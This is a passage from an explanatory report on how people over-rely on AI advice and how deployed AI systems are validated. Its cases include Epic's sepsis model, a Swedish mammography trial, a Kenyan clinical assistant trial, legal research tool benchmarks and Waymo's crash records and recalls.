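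On eight puzzles, the researchers labelled right answers as high confidence and wrong ones as low confidence. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the researchers reversed the labels, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five puzzles had medium-confidence labels.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the system's confidence was misplaced, because they rated its advice as slightly more useful when that confidence was justified. A simpler explanation is that people followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice. They abandoned their own correct answers far more readily when the wrong advice was confident, and they usually rejected correct advice when it was hesitant. Their usefulness ratings also depended more on how confident the system sounded than on whether its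 confidence was justified.

The labels were a good guide on eight of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, barely better than a coin toss, yet participants kept using them. So the benefit of a confidence score depends almost entirely on its quality. GPT-6 Sol, for example, reported at least 90% confidence in about three-quarters of its wrong answers on the medical exam questions. For those errors, which are the cases that matter most, showing a doctor the scores would be like showing them the reversed labels.

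The 20-point gain is also larger than one would expect from a real confidence score. In the well-matched condition, high confidence always meant that the answer was right, whereas even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The two conditions used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. Even accurate scores will sometimes lead users to reject a correct answer that came with low confidence.

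### Explanations

Another remedy is to have the system explain its answer. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians an image that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. With the biased model, the highlights often fell on areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the explanations, compared with 11.3 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the ordinary model, accuracy rose by 4.4 points with explanations and 2.9 without. The explanations therefore did little harm on average, but they did not protect clinicians from the biased model's errors.

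Liu and colleagues cite evidence that some explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis may be more persuasive than the diagnosis alone, and a busy reader may assume the reasons are good simply because they are given.

Explanations seem to reduce people's reliance on wrong AI answers when they make the answers quicker to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI's help. They relied less on its wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. The explanation did not help when checking it took about as much effort as solving the maze. Liu and colleagues cite a similar finding, that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

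A lawyer would therefore benefit more from a link to the paragraph cited for a claim than from a page describing how the tool reached that claim. The lawyer can read the paragraph in a minute and check whether it supports the claim.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who commit to an answer before they see the AI's have something to compare it with. Liu and colleagues recommend that trainee doctors state their own reasoning first. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other designs that force people to think, with 199 participants who chose ingredients for healthier meals. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the AI's answer and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would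 tend to pick a less safe one.

In medicine, it may matter less whether people see the AI's assessment before or after forming their own. Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a language model that compared its assessment with theirs. Clinicians who saw the model's assessment first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Clinicians with ordinary reference sources scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%, so a clinician who deferred to it would have done well. A model that is often wrong would provide a fairer test of whether deciding first helps.

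In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, all participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and confident wrong advice still led many of them to abandon correct answers. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment didn't measure how much worse people might do that way. It does suggest that deciding first is not enough on its own when the AI's advice sounds confident. Deciding first also takes time, because the person has to do the work the AI was supposed to save. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, but few lawyers would read 5,000 leases in full before looking at the dates a program extracted from them.

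### Training and warnings

Rules on human oversight often call for training, but there is little evidence of how much it helps. The physicians in Qazi's trial had received 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors. Training may have prevented some mistakes, which can't be determined because the trial had no untrained group, but it did not prevent enough of them. Giving the same course to 500 doctors at a hospital would take 10,000 hours of their time.

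Telling people about a system's limits is easier, but it does not help a driver recognise when the system is failing. The drivers who crashed on Victor's test track had received such instructions.

Skill in the underlying task looks more promising, because the senior breast-imaging residents could recognise wrong estimates. But they had more years of experience than the juniors and had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the study doesn't show that any particular course explains their success. Liu and colleagues propose that students practise on cases in which the AI's list of diagnoses includes plausible options that contradict how the body works. This would train them to find errors rather than just expect them. A medical school could test the idea by randomly assigning students to the exercises and measuring how many new planted errors they catch and how many correct suggestions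 they reject.

### Withholding doubtful suggestions

A system can also hide suggestions that are likely to be wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a strategy that reduced automation bias by selectively withholding an AI's recommendations. Withholding recommendations has an advantage over warnings because doctors can't follow the ones they don't see.

The arithmetic is like that for abstention, except that the gain and the loss now depend on the doctor who sees the advice. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, 90% of the time after a right suggestion and 45% of the time after a wrong one. Right advice then gains 15 points and wrong advice loses 30. If *g* is the gain, *l* the loss and *p* the chance that the suggestion is wrong, showing it changes accuracy by (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*. The system should withhold the suggestion when this is negative:

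withhold if *p* > *g*/(*g* + *l*) = 15/(15 + 30) = 1/3

The system should withhold more from a junior doctor who is more easily misled, because the loss from bad advice is larger. It could show nearly everything to a senior doctor who ignores bad advice.

Like the abstention rule, this rule needs a good estimate of *p*. It also assumes that the doctor does equally well alone on every case, but cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. If a program that usually marks suspicious areas on X-rays withholds its result, a doctor could take the unmarked image to mean that nothing is wrong. The screen should therefore state that the program has withheld its result, and a trial should check whether doctors then examine the image as carefully as they would without the program.

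### What simulations leave out

AI errors are much more common in most of these experiments than they should be in practice. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions for 30% of the test images, and the residents and puzzle solvers saw them for half of their cases. Researchers include this many errors because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough of them. But this means the overall accuracy figures don't apply in practice. If the most experienced radiologists responded to each error in the same way, they would be right about 71% of the time with 30% of suggestions wrong, and about 81% of the time with 2% wrong.

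However, people may respond differently to each error depending on how common errors are. People who see many errors may become suspicious, while someone who has seen a program be right 200 times in a row may stop checking. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets in visual search tasks when targets are rare. The experiments may therefore overstate how often wrong suggestions mislead people in total, but understate how likely each one is to mislead someone.

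The participants also worked without real pressure or consequences. The Spanish family doctors sat in a quiet room at home, with no patients waiting or at risk. Doctors at work are busier, which probably makes them check less, but knowing that a patient could die probably makes them check more. They can order a blood test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week, and any of these might reveal a mistake that a simulated case would count as final. Most experiments also end within a day, so they can't show how reliance changes over months as people learn how a tool tends to behave. For this reason, Fike and colleagues call for studies that follow people through repeated use.

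Observations from working clinics avoid some of this artificiality. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Sixty-seven of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 visits, using the model fully removed an existing risk. The clinicians might have made some of the 67 harmful decisions without the model. Finding out how many would require a comparison with cases where the model's suggestions were hidden from clinicians, as in the Spanish simulation.

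## External validation studies and clinical trials

Simulated cases can show how a clinician reacts to a wrong suggestion, but not how often a system makes one in a particular hospital or what happens to the patient afterwards. To find out, researchers compare a system's output with real patients' outcomes. They use four main kinds of study, which become slower and more expensive as they get closer to ordinary care.

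| Study | What researchers do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| New cases, same hospital | Run the finished system on later patients at the hospital that supplied its training data | Whether it learned more than the quirks of its training cases |
| New hospitals | Run it on patient records from other places | Whether it depends on one hospital's patients, equipment or habits |
| Silent trial | Run it on current patients without showing staff the output | Whether it works on live data, which can arrive late or incomplete |
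| Randomized trial | Assign patients or clinicians by chance to work with or without it | Whether using it changes what happens to patients |

A system can do well on old records and still need adjustment before use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes two tests of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, the AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist who had read them. The researchers then ran it silently at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the AI flags a mammogram. If the clinics had skipped this second test, the AI would have flagged too many women or too few.

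Hiding the output also keeps the system from influencing its own results. Suppose a program warns that a patient has a serious infection, and the doctor responds by ordering a blood culture and antibiotics. If researchers later identify infections by looking for those orders, the warning will look correct partly because it prompted them. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if it leads to early treatment that prevents the illness. A silent trial avoids both problems, but it can't show whether staff would have acted on the warning or had already noticed the illness.

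### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors can easily miss the early signs. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a program that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from their electronic records. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

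Epic reported a c-statistic of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), an independent test by University of Michigan researchers, found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 of the 38,455 hospitalizations studied, and only about one in eight of the hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the patients an alert could have helped most.

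The two results differ largely because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted cases hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients. A hospital that relied on Epic's figure would still have been misled, because it needs warnings about patients whose sepsis the staff have not yet recognised.

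Later tests found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on the hospital. At nine hospitals in a 2023 study, its c-statistic ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need a good warning system.

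### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. The new version outperformed the old one at all four.

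| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because the model had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Hospitals can't simply copy each other's settings. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, which would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms. The c-statistic also leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. MetroHealth had the highest c-statistic, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was rarer among its patients. At Michigan, the 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the results came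 back from a blood test the model requires. If we count them, the model caught only about 42% of cases in time.

These health systems were already acting on the alerts, which could have made the model look better than it was. Two silent trials avoided this problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system. Among 198,494 encounters, they counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under the definition used to train the model, but only 2,366 under the one used for US hospital quality reports. The c-statistic was 0.89 for the first definition and 0.94 for the second. Much of this apparent skill came from separating very sick people from those who didn't need to stay. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home,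 and among patients admitted from the emergency department, the c-statistic under the training definition was only 0.75.

The other silent trial, at three hospitals in the Boston area, used Epic's model without local retraining. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the same data in two ways. Judging the model by one score per patient, as most studies do, gave a c-statistic of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one. When they assessed the predictions made throughout each patient's stay, which is closer to what a nurse responding to alerts would see, the c-statistic fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The usual method ignores false alarms that patients with sepsis trigger early in their stay. It also makes the model look better because most patients without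 sepsis leave within hours, before the model has had much chance to raise a false alarm about them.

By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. None of these studies tested whether either version saves lives.

### How often performance falls at new sites

Medical AI models often do worse on outside data than in their developers' tests, and Epic's sepsis model is an especially well-known example. In Alice Yu and colleagues' 2022 review of 86 image-reading algorithms, 81% did worse on outside data, and about a quarter did much worse. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Three of the models performed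 below the range Epic had reported.

| Epic model | Reported by Epic | Average in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Not all of these drops mean that the model got worse. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model included only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because they resemble each other more than patients in general do. In the third, which covered adults aged 65 and over, the c-statistic was 0.82. The lower figures still matter to a cancer clinic, because its patients are like those in the first two studies. The developer's figure for the deterioration model held up on average, although results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

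For many products, the public can't make this comparison. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 of them and none for 218. For the other 180, the public documents didn't make clear whether there was one. Even when a study is reported, the public may learn little about it. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), 13 devices with such studies were later recalled, and only four of those studies described their design.

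Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. The devices also differed in other ways, and once Ren and colleagues accounted for these, the difference in recall rates became much less certain. The figures therefore don't establish that clinical studies prevent recalls. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy, because a program may miss cancers without ever attracting enough complaints to cause a recall.

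### The Swedish mammography trial

Some of the best evidence that AI can improve care comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported reading. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram in the AI-supported group a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, 10 out of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

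The researchers counted interval cancers as well as the cancers found at screening, because screening results alone don't reveal which cancers the readers missed. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
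| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening therefore found more cancers in the AI group without more false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference, roughly 82 cases against 93, could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it did, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

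This matters because the share of cancers found at screening can rise in two ways:

share found = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

For the AI group, this share is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, it would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding extra cancers at screening. Some of those cancers might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. The European panel considers this unlikely to explain the result, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. epocrates, a medical reference service, also notes that the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the larger and more aggressive kinds. These signs are encouraging, but longer follow-up would be a better test.

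The trial supports using the AI's own score to decide which mammograms need a second reader, because the researchers waited to find out which cancers that arrangement missed. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results don't justify letting the AI read alone. They also may not apply directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and the AI would have no second reader to replace.

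### A language model in Kenyan clinics

There is much less evidence of this kind for language models. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 1,048 used real patients' data and only 19 were prospective randomized trials.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest such trials, with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The assistant read the officer's notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Staff who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned three and 14 days after the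 visit to ask how the patient was.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or harm from a wrong prescription. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the assistant helped patients.

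Independent doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the documented diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. If the trial had measured only this, it would have looked like a clear success. Better notes may lead to better health in some cases, but most patients in these clinics recover regardless of what the officer writes.

The officers also left much of the assistant's advice unused. The reviewers considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of 1,000 cases with a red signal. Officers followed it fully in only 195 of them, and the reviewers judged the officer's decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716. These figures imply that in more than 400 cases an officer had no good reason for not fully following sound advice, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed.

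The trial found no sign that the assistant caused serious harm, but it could not rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was a large effect to expect from software in clinics that already audited their own care.

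### Independent tests of legal research tools

Legal AI has no equivalent of these trials. The best-known independent test is the 2024 evaluation of commercial research tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, which Demir cites. They asked the tools more than 200 legal questions, some with a false premise, and checked whether each answer was right and whether the cited source supported it. LexisNexis's tool gave a false or unsupported answer 17% of the time, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool did so 33% of the time.

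Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing had found about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask. As with Epic, both figures could be correct, because the company and the researchers tested different things. A lawyer with routine questions might get accuracy closer to the company's figure, while one with an unusual case might do worse. Outsiders could examine the questions and answers only from the Stanford study, so they had to trust the company's report of its own results.

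In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI tested three newer legal research tools, ChatGPT and human lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. This suggests that the tools have become useful for research, although the scoring differed too much from Stanford's to show how far error rates have fallen. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. If testing is voluntary, vendors that expect poor results can decline, and lawyers may have less evidence about widely used tools than about others.

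Such tests are still rare. According to Williams, the New York State Bar Association's guidelines tell lawyers to vet their tools for reliability, but the association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. At least one judge has improvised an experiment on an AI tool while deciding a case.

### When lawyers disagree about the right answer

Legal tools are hard to validate partly because experts must decide what counts as an error. A tool might cite a real case for a proposition that the court stated only in passing, and lawyers could disagree about whether the citation is good support or misleading. Suppose two lawyers grade 100 answers. Both accept 70, both reject 15, and they disagree about the other 15. The tool's error rate could be anywhere from 15% to 30%, and grading more answers would not narrow this range. A third lawyer could break the ties,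 but the grades for the disputed answers would then depend on one person's opinion.

The sepsis studies show that doctors disagree about definitions too, but Dutta and colleagues could apply each definition by computer to nearly 200,000 encounters and report all the results. In law, someone has to read the answers. If two lawyers each spend half an hour on each of 200 answers, testing one version of one tool takes them 200 hours in total.

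The right answer to a legal question also varies by place and time. Williams cites a New York judge who observed that AI-drafted filings often ignore binding decisions of the state's own appeal courts. A tool with this flaw could still score well on questions about federal law. A test set also goes out of date when a court overrules an earlier decision.

Omissions may be easier to test than the quality of an argument. A law firm could take 100 research questions from closed cases in which its lawyers had agreed on the binding precedents, ask the tool the same questions, and count how many of those precedents it missed. The questions would have to come from private files, since the tool might have learned the answers from published opinions. This test would measure an error that lawyers can't find by reviewing a draft, though it wouldn't show whether the tool argues well.

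### Versions that change during a study

Researchers often finish a study after the product has changed. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients from April to July 2025 and was published in June 2026, after OpenAI had released several newer models. Epic's second sepsis model had been on the market for more than three years when Wong and colleagues published their results. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received software updates.

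An updated AI system can be better than the version tested in a trial and still behave differently. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Under the Swedish rule, the update would send more of these cancers to two radiologists, which should help. But both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, so there is no reason to expect the update to catch more of those.

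Comparisons like this can show whether a trial's results still apply after the program is updated. Researchers can run the new version on stored images from women whose outcomes they already know, without waiting another two years. If it ranks the cancers at least as well as the old version and sends a similar number of women to a second reader, a screening service has good grounds for using it. A company that replaced the program with an entirely different model, or removed the second reader, would need a new trial.

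### Whether every hospital should run its own tests

The differences between sites are a strong reason for local validation. A hospital that knew only the original Epic model's average c-statistic, 0.65, could not have told whether to expect 0.54 or 0.72. The hospital also has to repeat the test as its patients and software change. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes checks every year, after each update, and whenever the mix of patients changes. If accuracy or calibration fell well below the level measured at adoption, the hospital would have to investigate, recalibrate the tool or suspend it. Kelly leaves the exact limits to each health system and has the vendor produce the evidence for the hospital to verify. The hospital should at least choose which patients are included, because otherwise the check could become another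 test controlled by the developer.

Small hospitals may be unable to test models on their own data. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that about two-thirds of US hospitals used predictive models, and that only 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own data. Wealthier hospitals were more likely to have done so. Small hospitals can also have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely, which a larger budget would not change. The study by Dutta and colleagues included two small rural hospitals, which together had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months but only 31 cases of sepsis under one common definition. If the model detected 60% of those cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 77%.

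Small law offices face a similar problem. Williams argues that legal aid offices and trial judges should not have to measure AI reliability, and that computer scientists should build shared benchmarks and tools for testing AI on private files. Each office would then not have to invent its own method, though someone would still have to decide which answers are right.

Hospitals can share much of the work of validation without sharing patient records. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each health system analysed its own patients by the same method, and the researchers combined only the results. A small hospital could join a group like this and check how the model performs in similar hospitals, including the worst results as well as the average. It could then use its own few cases to look for large problems, since thirty-one cases are enough to detect a model that misses nearly all of them.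 Other large problems include blood test results that never reach the model and a threshold that flags half the ward.

This is weaker than a full local study, but much better than relying on the vendor's figure. It makes sense to ask vendors to pay for the testing, since they sell the same product to hundreds of hospitals. If nobody can afford to test a tool in small hospitals, those hospitals should keep their existing checks and use the tool's alerts in addition to them. They should not treat the absence of an alert as reassurance about a patient.

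## What the records of deployed systems show

Systems usually stay in use long after a validation study ends. Companies, courts and regulators record some of what goes wrong, such as crashes, invented citations and injuries to patients. These records can cover far more cases than any study. How much we can learn from them depends on who has to report problems and whether anyone also counts the cases that went well.

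### Waymo's crash rates

The most detailed public record of a driverless service comes from Waymo, which publishes its robotaxis' crash rates on trips without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles on these trips in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes the crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and includes them regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police reports and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties.

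| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are estimates based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, assuming the human rate is exact. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Even with so few crashes, the smallest reduction within the interval is still large.

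A comparison like this can mislead if the two sides count different things. Robotaxi companies report almost every injury crash, but NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32% of theirs to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

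The human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer, but it is a lower standard than the "careful and competent" driver in British law. Waymo says nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million robotaxi miles. The robotaxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

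The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sorted crashes into 11 types, and Waymo's current figures use the same approach. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, where human drivers would have had 169. These rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so outsiders can't tell from these totals how often a robotaxi braked unexpectedly and how often the driver behind was distracted.

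All these figures combine several versions of the software and hardware, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. Recent versions have more weight in the totals because the fleet has grown. But a passenger can't tell from the figures whether last month's update made the cars safer or less safe.

### An independent analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the reports that robotaxi companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes. They kept only the 22% that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

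Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of the remaining crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They cover different periods and kinds of crash. Waymo also gives more weight to busier districts, which raises the human rate in the comparison and probably widens the gap. In Waymo's figures, the human injury rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix. These differences are a reason for caution about using either result as a single estimate for San Francisco.

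IIHS analysed the data independently, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. Hiding many injury crashes would be difficult, since injured people complain and NHTSA can investigate. Mileage is harder for outsiders to verify, but if Waymo had overstated it by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%. Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as that of human drivers.

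### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo has driven 271 million miles, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Their figure assumes no deaths, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco caused a fatal crash that involved an empty Waymo car. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. The difference between three deaths and one or two could easily be chance.

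Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to establish a separate rate for fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish one. It has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all of them when the software replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations have the same weakness as Aurora's simulations of crashes that people caused. The reduction in serious injuries is better evidence about deaths, since speed and impaired driving contribute to both.

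### Federal crash reports and supervised systems

US crash data on automated driving come from companies' reports under NHTSA's 2021 order. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, says an amendment eased some of the reporting requirements from June 2025. Companies must now report the more serious crashes within five days of learning about them, and other crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. They don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, though Waymo does so voluntarily. IIHS also counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, but without mileage it couldn't say whether either company's cars crashed more often than Waymo's.

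It would be tempting to compare driverless cars with level 2 systems, which steer and brake while a driver supervises. The reports don't allow this, for several reasons:

- Companies have to report a minor crash of a driverless car, but a level 2 crash only if it is more serious, for example if an airbag deploys or someone goes to hospital.
- A robotaxi company monitors its own fleet. The maker of a privately owned car may never learn about a crash, or whether the system was on, unless the car transmits data.
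- Drivers choose when to use a level 2 system, often on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.
- NHTSA found that companies had sometimes labelled supervised systems as driverless and vice versa.

Even with perfect reporting, the two crash rates would measure different things. Suppose a level 2 system makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and its drivers correct 99 of them, so the record contains one crash. That rate fairly measures how well the system and its drivers perform together but greatly overstates how safely the system would drive alone. If drivers became complacent and corrected only 95 mistakes, the crash rate would rise fivefold with no change to the software.

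### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where the cars may go. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing. By then all the affected cars had received new software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is nevertheless examining further incidents with school buses that happened in Austin in January 2026.

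On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an unofficial registry, the agency stated that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the update was complete.

This shows that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but the update may still have reduced it. Almost a year had passed since the update, the fleet had grown, and schools and journalists were watching for incidents. If the cars encountered five times as many stopped school buses after the update as before, the number of incidents could double while the rate per encounter fell by 60%. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after it.

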